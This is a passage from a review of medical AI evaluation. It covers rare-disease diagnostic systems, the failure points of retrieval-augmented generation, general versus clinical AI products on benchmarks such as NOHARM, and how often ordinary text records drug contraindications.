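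RaDaR also has the best evidence that such a system can help doctors. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, working in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could use RaDaR. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty. The 76 who finished, 40 in the internet-only group and 36 in the RaDaR group, had a median of four years' experience.

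Without any help, physicians in the internet group diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly and those in the RaDaR group 13.3%. With help, physicians using only the internet diagnosed 28.0% correctly and those using RaDaR 49.4%, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

The physicians also rated their confidence after each case. The RaDaR group had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. The RaDaR group made fewer errors overall, but it made more errors with high or very high confidence, about 60 in 180 cases compared with about 39 in 200. A doctor who is confidently wrong is less likely to order another test or refer the patient.

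The trial used written cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The comparison group had only internet search, so the trial can't show how RaDaR compares with a grounded system or an ordinary chatbot.

### Test cases that a system can look up

Many test cases come from published papers, which these systems also search and learn from, so a high score may show only that a system has found or recalled the published case. The review rated 18 of its 19 sets of results at high risk of bias for this reason.

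DeepRare's bank of earlier cases shows how much this can matter. Zhao and colleagues removed any case identical to a test case, but left in other patients with the same disease. They then measured each part of the system separately, using GPT-4o as the language model:

| Collection | GPT-4o alone | With the case bank | With web search and other tools, without the case bank | Full DeepRare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
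| MME | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| HMS | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on RAMEDIS came from the case bank. RAMEDIS has 624 cases but only 74 diseases, so the bank usually contains another patient with the same disease. The Hannover patients (HMS) had few close matches in the bank, and searching it added nothing.

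Looking up an earlier patient is a good way to make a diagnosis, but only if the bank includes one with the same disease. For the 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases were missing from the bank, the full system's top-1 accuracy was 37.3%. That is 11 points better than DeepSeek-V3 alone, but far below the 58.3% that DeepRare reached on all the Xinhua cases.

DeepRare might also find the answer outside the case bank, because it searches PubMed and the open web, where it could find the paper that a test case came from. The Phenopacket Store has a different problem because its records already include the variant that causes the patient's disease and average 1.1 variants per case, leaving almost no others to rule out. RareSeek-R1 named the right disease for 47.9% of these cases from the variant alone, a much easier task than the one a genetics laboratory faces.

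Models that rely on what they learned in training have a similar weakness. One such model in the review, MINT, was right in 47.6% of cases for diseases in its training data and 7.0% for diseases that weren't. A retrieval system reached 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases, which is still poor. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that extra training on cases often made models worse at unfamiliar hospitals, while a model trained to search for evidence did better.

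The same caution applies to RaDaR's result against Exomiser-type software. On the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues collected, RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 48.2%, higher than that of any phenotype-matching program tested. But those cases come from 726 published studies and RaDaR learned from published case reports, so Chen and colleagues say they can't rule out an overlap. The results on their hospital records, which were never public, are better evidence of RaDaR's accuracy.

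### What counts as a right answer

Rare diseases are classified into groups of related disorders, so a grader has to decide how specific a diagnosis must be to count as correct. On one of their benchmarks, Chen and colleagues accepted a broader name only if it covered fewer than ten disorders. For a patient with long-chain 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency, which impairs the body's ability to burn fat, "3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency" would be accepted, but not "metabolic disease with cataract". For their hospital records, they accepted only the exact disease or a synonym.

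KGRD's 81.9% is not comparable with DeepRare's 57.2% because it uses a looser standard. It counts a diagnosis as clinically useful if graders judged it close enough to the confirmed one. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting exact matches first and counting broader categories as correct only in a secondary analysis.

The rule for grading a diagnosis as correct can change a result a lot. In 38.5% of the 200 DeepRare misses that specialists reviewed, the system had named a disease with nearly the same signs, often confusing Cornelia de Lange syndrome with a disorder caused by changes in the gene CTCF. In another 15.5%, it had named a related disease with a similar underlying cause. A lenient grader could count both groups, 54% of these misses, as successes. A near miss may be good enough for a doctor deciding which gene panel to order, but it may not be for parents who want to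 know the risk to their next child, because the faulty gene is different.

GPT-4o graded DeepRare by comparing its five suggestions with the confirmed diagnosis and giving the rank of the match. The instructions didn't say how close a match had to be. Automatic grading can work well when the rule is clear. On the benchmark Chen and colleagues used, GPT-4o's agreement with two clinicians on the first suggestion had kappa values of 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the top five, the values were 0.83 and 0.87, close to the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.89).

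### Patients who already have a diagnosis

The benchmarks use patients who already have a diagnosis, because every test case needs a known answer. Their records are often more complete than those of patients who have just begun seeking a diagnosis, and their diseases are ones that doctors managed to recognise. None of the 15 studies in the review followed new patients over time or measured whether a system shortened the wait for a diagnosis. No outside group had repeated any of the results.

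Chen and colleagues replayed the records of 113 patients visit by visit, with RaDaR listing up to ten possible diseases each time. Its list included the correct disease before doctors first recorded suspecting it in 61.1% of cases, at the same visit in 25.7%, and never in 13.3%. The average lead was 1.9 months.

One patient had had an overgrowth of fatty tissue on the left side of the body for 16 years, and exome sequencing of a blood sample had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested an overgrowth disorder caused by mutations in the gene PIK3CA. The doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a test on the affected tissue later supported the diagnosis. Blood tests often miss this disorder because only some of the body's cells carry the mutation.

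The 1.9 months are a small part of these patients' wait, which averaged 46 months from the first symptom, including about 40 before they reached the hospitals in the study. An earlier suggestion helps only if a doctor acts on it, and a list of ten diseases contains at least nine wrong ones that someone may want to test for.

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting much earlier, with a system that searches a hospital's entire electronic records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease. Most people in those records have no such disease, so false alarms are the main difficulty.

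Zhao and colleagues tested an add-on to DeepRare on 6,052 people, a fifth of whom had a rare disease. It caught 86% of the rare cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of the other people, so most of those it flagged did have a rare disease. If only one person in 100 had a rare disease, the same error rates would mean that about five in six of the people flagged did not have one.

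## When does retrieval improve an answer, and when does it make it worse?

In the rare-disease tests, a basic search gave DeepSeek-V3 more correct first guesses but made the right disease less likely to appear in its top five. Retrieved passages can lead a model to drop a right answer as well as to find one. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had people with medical training check each stage, from the passages found to the finished answer, to see where the process goes wrong.

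### Checking every stage

The Yale-led researchers used 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation platform and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. Both models date from 2024, so the detailed findings come from weaker models than clinicians can use now.

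Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published medical systems and deliberately copied their common choices to build a typical retrieval system. The software compared each question with a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. It then gave the model the top 16 passages without rewriting the question or filtering the results.

The researchers judged the passages against 1,924 "must-have statements", about ten per question, each a single fact essential to an adequate answer. Clinicians had already marked these statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from experts' written explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices.

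Eighteen annotators then made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students compared each passage with each must-have statement and traced each reference in an answer back to the passage it came from. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the answers were factual and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

Kim and colleagues measured the search in three ways, where *k* is the number of passages counted from the top of the list:

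- Precision at *k* is the share of those passages that support at least one must-have statement.
- The miss rate at *k* is the share of questions for which none of them does.
- Coverage at *k* is the share of must-have statements that at least one of them supports.

Suppose an adequate answer about apixaban in atrial fibrillation needs five statements: the usual dose, the reduced dose, and the cut-offs for age, weight and creatinine. The search returns four passages. The first gives the usual dose, the third gives both doses, and the other two are about surgery. Precision at 4 is 2/4, or 50%, and coverage is 2/5, or 40%. If a second question gets four useless passages, average precision over both questions is 25%, average coverage is 20%, and the miss rate is 50%.

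If the fifth apixaban passage contains all three cut-offs and the next three are useless, coverage at 8 is 100% for this question, but precision falls to 3/8, or 37.5%. A longer list includes more of the facts but also more irrelevant text for the model to read.

The real search did poorly on all three measures:

| First 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam questions | All 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
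| Precision | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Results were worse on exam questions, probably because these questions describe a patient without naming the disease to look up. The passage needed for the diagnosis may share few words with the question.

### What the models did with the passages

Even when the search found relevant passages, the models often did not use them. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received and Llama 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. GPT-4o's references matched no retrieved passage in 11.1% of cases, and Llama's in 34.5%. The researchers checked a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

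Kim and colleagues called an answer factual only if every statement in it was correct. By that standard, retrieval lowered the share of factual answers from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, and annotators agreed only moderately when they judged the same statements twice (an alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), so its true size is uncertain. But both models also gave fewer complete answers with retrieval, and the share of individual statements that were correct fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

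The annotations make it possible to see which facts went missing. This table shows how fully the answers covered the must-have statements, sorted by what happened to the supporting passage:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
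| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Retrieval helped only in the first row. In the other two, the models left out facts that they had supplied from memory without passages. A model given 16 passages seems to write about what they contain, and it is more likely to omit facts that they lack. Kim and colleagues identified incomplete coverage as the first of two failure points.

The models also cited irrelevant passages. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were correct, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined the safety of different doses. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some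 of them in its answer.

The evidence for this second failure point is weaker, because hard questions may produce both bad passages and bad answers. Unlike the table of missing facts, the figures for irrelevant citations don't include the same model's unaided answer to the same question for comparison.

### Rewriting the question and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues then tried a remedy for each failure. To find more of the required facts, they had the model first answer the question without retrieval, reasoning step by step, and used that answer as the search query. The query then names a disease even when the patient's story does not.

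To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 question-and-passage pairs labelled by the annotators. This filter reads the top 256 passages, and the software gives the model the highest-ranked ones that pass. If none passes, the model answers without any. The filter is far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.62 against the annotators' labels, but GPT-4o scored only 0.44 without training for the task.

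The researchers tested both remedies together on 2,374 new questions from five medical exam benchmarks, with nine models, up to 32 passages per question and no change to the filter. The models appear here in order of their unaided accuracy:

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Rewriting and filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
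| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The remedies beat ordinary retrieval every time, but the two strongest models still did best with no passages. GPT-5.4's loss of 2.6 points with ordinary retrieval is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-point loss that remained with the remedies could be.

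The pattern was the same on harder cases. On 1,278 clinical cases published by the JAMA journals, GPT-5.4's score fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with ordinary retrieval and recovered to 84.4% with the remedies. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 55.1% to 60.1% with the remedies.

Published cases may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also used 2,019 dermatology records from Yale's hospitals, which were never public. With the remedies, Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis matched the recorded one in 54.7% of cases, up from 44.2%. Hospital rules prevented the researchers from using GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on these records, so nobody knows whether the strongest model would have lost accuracy on them too. Dermatologists also reviewed 40 of the cases without knowing which method had produced each list of diagnoses. Every method, with or without retrieval, missed a severe or urgent diagnosis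 in six of the 40.

Rewriting the query helped more than filtering. On the exam benchmarks, rewriting alone added 4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and filtering alone added 3.9. For the larger Llama, the gains were 2.4 and 1.0 points. But a rewritten query is limited by the model's first guess. In one child's case, the first answer favoured parvovirus, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had.

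In a second check, on 27 of the JAMA cases, experts found that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited were still irrelevant after both remedies. The number of cases with no relevant passage among the first eight rose from five to six. Accuracy had improved, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Why stronger models gain less

Retrieval corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If a model alone is right on a share *a* of the questions, and retrieval corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones, then

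$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-a)\,f-a\,b.$$

In an invented example, retrieval corrects 15% of a model's wrong answers (*f*) and makes 5% of its right answers wrong (*b*). A model that starts at 54% accuracy gains about four points, because it has 46 wrong answers in every 100 to correct. A model that starts at 85% has only 15, and it loses two points. For a model with starting accuracy *a* to break even, *f* has to be *a*/(1 − *a*) times as large as *b*, which is about 1.2 times at 54%, nearly six times at 85%, and 11.5 times at 92%.

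In practice, *f* probably shrinks too. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already hold most of what textbooks and common benchmarks contain, so the evidence they still need is more specialised and harder to find.

### A pharmacy test in which every model gained

*DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains. The study tested eleven models on 141 multiple-choice questions from a preparation service for the US pharmacist licensing exam. Without help, the models' scores ranged from 46% for two small Llama models to 89% for OpenAI's o3 and 92% for GPT-5.

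The researchers then added retrieval to five of the models. For each question, o3 extracted three to six key terms. The software sent these to Medical Chat, a medical chatbot, which returned up to 200 words on the drug's uses, dose limits and contraindications. The model being tested received the question and this text.

| Model | Alone | With retrieval | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
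| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 46% | 67% | 21 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 (8B) | 46% | 59% | 13 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 61% | 71% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 9 |

In the study by Kazemzadeh and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gained nine points from a starting score of 75%. In the Yale-led study, the models that started at about 76% gained at most 1.5 points. One likely reason is that the first study supplied a short text about the right drug, whereas the Yale-led search supplied up to 32 passages, many of them irrelevant.

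The text also came from Medical Chat, one of the eleven models tested, which scored 85% alone, more than any of the five did with its help. The search terms may sometimes have pointed to the answer too, because o3 chose them and would have got 89% of the questions right itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from weak models copying stronger ones. Kazemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that using Medical Chat as both a source and a tested model may be circular. They considered openFDA and three other public drug databases as sources, but decided that these lacked the clinical synthesis that exam questions require.

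Retrieval should fix some of the reported errors, such as confusing Tavist (clemastine) with Tavist ND (loratadine), a different antihistamine sold under nearly the same name. It is less likely to fix others, such as faulty arithmetic or mismatched units, because they don't come from a lack of knowledge.

Kazemzadeh and colleagues did not test GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-4o with retrieval, so their results don't show whether it would have helped the best models. GPT-5 got only about 11 of the 141 questions wrong, so retrieval could have raised its score by at most about eight percentage points.

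### General models against clinical products

Doctors mostly choose between finished products, and several studies in 2026 compared these directly. The NYU Langone comparison, in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June. Eric Oermann and colleagues used 500 licensing-exam questions from a benchmark called MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores:

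| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On the exam questions, OpenEvidence got only three fewer answers right than Claude. The company has since replaced its model, and Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the replacement, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA in September.

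*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the journal's peer reviewers worried that general models might have been trained on the benchmark answers. In response, the researchers added 100 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Three physicians from a panel of 12 scored each answer without knowing its source. The general models again scored higher, and the two clinical products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. Prior exposure to benchmark answers can't easily explain this last result.

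OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house tool, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. The researchers published only some of the 100 questions, as examples.

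Another June study reached the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians judged answers in their own specialty, again without knowing which system had written each one. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

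OpenEvidence ran this survey, although none of the researchers works for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who completed it had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin. Physicians who compared answers to HealthBench questions preferred them too, though OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14 points.

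The physicians typically spent about two minutes on each pair of answers, too little time to check many facts against the literature. They tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which hurt GPT-5.5 because its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources, but in the main analysis the physicians saw the text of the answers without citations. The results were similar for a smaller group who saw the citations.

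### NOHARM

The largest comparison is NOHARM, a benchmark by researchers mainly at Stanford and Harvard that scores the harm an AI system's advice could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) revised it thoroughly in July 2026. Its 100 cases are adapted from written questions that Stanford doctors sent to specialists. Each case also has ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice.

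For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, from actions that could cause severe harm to actions that could cause severe harm if omitted. For a simple bladder infection, failing to test the urine is an error of omission, and prescribing an opioid is an error of commission. A grading program matches a system's advice to the list and weights severe errors 24 times as heavily as mild ones. The program agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

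Among 20 language models and four clinical retrieval products, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical products had the lowest rates and lost less accuracy than general models when the details of a case changed. Differences in harm rates among the four products were not statistically significant. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

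The scoring program often marks advice as omitted when an answer implies it but doesn't state it, so it favours explicit, complete plans. When Wu and colleagues added instructions to be thorough, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse, probably because the products already have carefully written instructions. The products still led as a group under every set of instructions, so better prompting explains only part of their lead. A penalty for excessive length barely changed the ranking. Some of the researchers consult for Google or Google DeepMind, whose models finished behind the products, so those ties are unlikely to explain the result.

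NOHARM did not check citations, so a system could score well with poor references. The project also included a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, who wrote better plans with AI than without it but often left out good advice from the AI. The researchers supplied GPT-5.4, a general model, so the trial did not test retrieval.

### Who advertised which ranking

Several companies publicised their NOHARM results:

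- AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announces first place for its assistant LiSA, with a score of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases.
- Doximity also announced that it ranked first overall for safety, and Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, repeated in October that its assistant, Doximity Ask, had beaten the leading general models. Phull is the company's chief medical officer.
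- OpenEvidence (2026) promoted a finding about popularity, that physicians chose its tool over every other AI chatbot combined.
- Medscape, a medical news and reference service, advertised its own NOHARM result in November.

Two companies claimed first place in a study that found no significant difference between the leading products. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that OpenEvidence's chief executive disputed Doximity's score and objected to companies asking for re-tests. Wu and colleagues disclose that one system's maker asked for a repeat of a smaller manual test, saying it had been in the middle of an update, and they show both results.

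The order was also different before the revision. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* gives the ranking from the earlier version, which mixes the two kinds of system: AMBOSS LiSA (62.3%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.9%), Glass Health (59.0%) and GPT-5 (58.3%). The researchers changed both the benchmark and the list of systems, so the rise in AMBOSS's score from 62.3% to 86.15% doesn't measure how much its product improved.

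### How all these results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. Each group that used real ones took them from a different place:

| Where the questions came from | Who judged the answers | Which systems did best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' queries to an institution's own ChatGPT service | 12 physicians at one institution | General models |
| Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence | 149 physicians in 36 US states | OpenEvidence |
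| Doctors' written questions to Stanford specialists | A program using physicians' ratings | Four clinical products |

In each of the first two rows, the winner was the kind of tool the doctors had originally asked. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors use the two kinds for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of the senior researchers on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases.

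Results also depend on the form of the test. Exam questions list the possible answers and reward one correct choice, which suits a model that has learned the textbook material. NOHARM cases are open-ended and penalise omissions, so a model that scores above 90% on exam questions can still lose marks for not telling a patient when to come back.

Like the dosing tests of whole products, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of retrieval. Phull describes Doximity Ask as combining a literature search with medical calculators, structured drug data, multi-step reasoning and corrections from practising physicians, and any of these could account for its score. The general models in the study by Feng and colleagues could search the web, so that study compared different ways of using sources. To measure what retrieval contributes, researchers have to test the same model with and without it, as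 the Yale-led researchers did. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating that test whenever the model, search method, collection or intended use changes.

Such tests suggest that retrieval helps more when the model has not already learned the fact in training. In the dosing studies, supplying the well-known limits for paracetamol helped models far less than supplying a panel's own principles for potassium. Kim and colleagues likewise expect retrieval to remain useful to strong models for recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's record, which a model may not have learned in training. Their exam questions contained few facts of this kind, so GPT-5.4's losses on them may not carry over to a question about a recent label change.

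## What happens when the source does not contain the answer?

Retrieval helps with facts that a model has not learned only if the source contains them. A better search might have found some of the facts that Kim and colleagues' search missed, but sources often lack facts about drug safety, rare diseases and certain groups of patients.

### Drug safety facts missing from ordinary text

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured how often ordinary medical text records a drug's benefits and dangers. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications at random from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph that combines 20 medical sources. They looked for the name of each condition in the drug's Wikipedia article and in up to 40 PubMed abstracts. Alternative names counted, but names of broader diseases did not, because "liver disease" doesn't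 identify cirrhosis.

Wikipedia and PubMed together contained 29.0% of the indications and 15.9% of the contraindications. The wording of the PubMed search accounts for little of this gap. Half of the abstracts came from a query about adverse effects and contraindications, but this raised PubMed's coverage of contraindications only from 10.2% to 11.4%.

Well-known drugs have longer articles than obscure ones, so the researchers compared each drug only with itself. Three indications and three contraindications make nine pairs per drug. The within-drug odds ratio is the number of pairs in which the text names only the indication, divided by the number in which it names only the contraindication:

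$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\sum_d a_d\,e_d}{\sum_d b_d\,c_d}$$

For drug *d*, the text names *a* indications and omits *b*, and it names *c* contraindications and omits *e*. If each indication is paired with each contraindication, the text names only the indication in *a* × *e* pairs and only the contraindication in *b* × *c* pairs. Suppose that the text on drug A names two of its three indications and one of its three contraindications, and that the text on drug B names one of three indications and one of three contraindications. Drug A has 2 × 2 = 4 pairs in which the text names only the indication and 1 × 1 = 1 in which it names only the contraindication. Drug B has two of each. The odds ratio is (4 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2. The general formula also divides each product by the drug's number of facts, but that number is six for every drug here, so it cancels out.

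For Wikipedia and PubMed together, the odds ratio was 2.19, where 1 would mean no gap between indications and contraindications. List length could contribute to the gap, because PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article can't list dozens of them. The gap shrank from about 12 percentage points for drugs with three to five facts of a kind to about two for drugs with 13 or more, but a clear gap remained overall after adjusting for the number of facts.

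The researchers found FDA labels for 472 of the drugs, and these showed no such gap. The full labels mentioned 23.7% of the indications and 22.9% of the contraindications (odds ratio 1.05). But the "Contraindications" section mentioned only 2.6% of the contraindications. This section lists formal prohibitions, whereas most of PrimeKG's contraindications are warnings, such as the higher risk of a heart attack with the painkiller ketorolac. Labels usually put these under boxed warnings, precautions or adverse reactions. Software that retrieves only the "Contraindications" section would therefore miss almost all of PrimeKG's contraindications.

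The whole label appears to omit three-quarters of the contraindications, but strict matching accounts for part of this. The boxed warning for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin mentions myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. PrimeKG lists it as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", so the study counts the label as naming only a broader disease. A clinician would say that the label covers the risk. Rayeed and colleagues leave it to a future clinical review to determine how many of the other omissions are real.

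### How models respond when the fact is missing

The researchers also tested small open language models on 856 multiple-choice questions about these facts. Each question offered five diseases, mostly close relatives of one another, and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The models answered with and without a passage of up to 1,800 characters from Wikipedia and PubMed. The table gives averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

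| What the passage names | Change in accuracy, indications | Change in accuracy, contraindications | Abstention on contraindications, without and with the passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The disease itself | +11.1 points | +14.2 points | 36.2% and 41.6% |
| Only the disease family | −8.2 points | +0.3 points | 42.1% and 54.4% |
| Neither | −11.3 points | −8.9 points | 43.3% and 76.2% |

When the passage contained the needed fact, the models used facts about dangers at least as well as facts about benefits. When the passage named neither the disease nor its family, the models abstained far more often, even on questions they had answered correctly from memory. The researchers consider abstention the right response to such a passage, but it reduces the number of correct answers.

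Passages that name only the disease family cause a different problem, because models abstain less and give more wrong answers. *CLADE*, a companion paper (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), gives the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia. Given such passages, the model Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.1% of questions wrongly, compared with 2.5% when the passage named neither the disease nor its family. After allowing for how the models answered without a passage, naming the family cut abstention by 13.8 percentage points, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

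To check that the family name was the cause, the researchers edited 130 passages that named the right disease. Replacing the disease's name with that of its family lowered abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence. A larger model with 14 billion parameters behaved similarly. Filtering out low-confidence answers did not solve the problem, and neither did telling the models to abstain when the passage named only a broad category.

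The multiple-choice format partly exaggerates the problem, because a system writing freely could answer "hyperlipidemia" and be correct according to its source. But the format also makes the task easier, since recognising a disease in a list takes less knowledge than recalling it. Without a list, no model named the exact disease when the passage gave only its family. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so clinical products may respond quite differently.

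A medical ontology, a standard tree of diseases and their subtypes, can sometimes supply the missing detail. For 98.5% of 410 facts, the ontology's list of diseases in the right family included the answer. Finding the right family was the hard part, and the whole procedure recovered at most 26.8% of the answers. The best way to choose from the list was to pick the disease with the most PubMed abstracts, regardless of the drug. This rule would nearly always miss the rarest disease in a family.

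### Choosing the source by the type of question

Drug labels cover dangers as well as benefits, so Rayeed and colleagues tried looking up safety questions in the label and questions about a drug's uses in Wikipedia and PubMed. On the 135 contraindication questions whose label named the answer, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. For example, all three models named the wrong heart disease in a question about the migraine drug sumatriptan when they used Wikipedia and PubMed, and all three were right with the label. On the 211 contraindication questions whose label did not name the answer, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.2%.

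The gain over all 726 questions was therefore small:

| Source | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | 43.1% | 30.8% | 26.1% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed for every question | 42.2% | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| FDA label for every question | 40.3% | 14.1% | 45.5% |
| Source chosen by type of question | 43.8% | 16.8% | 39.5% |

Choosing the source by type added 1.5 points over Wikipedia and PubMed, which could be due to chance. Having any passage at all had a larger effect. It cut wrong answers by about half and left the number of right answers almost unchanged.

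A live system would probably gain less from choosing the source than the test system did. The test software already had the type of each question, and the researchers cut each passage around mentions of the right answer or its family. Choosing the wrong source would also reduce accuracy, since using the label for questions about a drug's uses lowered it by 6.6 points.

Rayeed and colleagues recommend checking that the label names the condition before answering. This is easy when a doctor asks whether a patient with myasthenia gravis can take ciprofloxacin, because the question contains the term to look for, but impossible when someone asks for all the conditions that rule out a drug. A match can also mislead. The label retrieved for the acne drug tretinoin warned about bowel disease, but only because the product also contained the antibiotic clindamycin.

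If the label doesn't mention the condition, the system has to decide what that omission means. The South Korean data used by Bang and colleagues are an official list of restrictions, so a drug's absence from it is informative. Their model answer for Mirta tablets in pregnancy is that the list contains no restriction and the decision is up to the physician. A doctor can learn almost nothing from a contraindication's absence from a Wikipedia article, because these articles name only about a tenth of contraindications. Even with an official list, the system can mistake a failed search for a missing entry.

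### Checking the passages and abstaining

A more general safeguard is to check whether the retrieved passages can answer the question before the model tries to. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even one that is false or incomplete. A passage that gives only the usual 5 mg dose of apixaban would probably pass, although an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg needs 2.5 mg.

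Leaving the model that writes the answer to judge whether the documents contain it works poorly. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model. Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to refuse more of the answerable ones, up to 29.7%.

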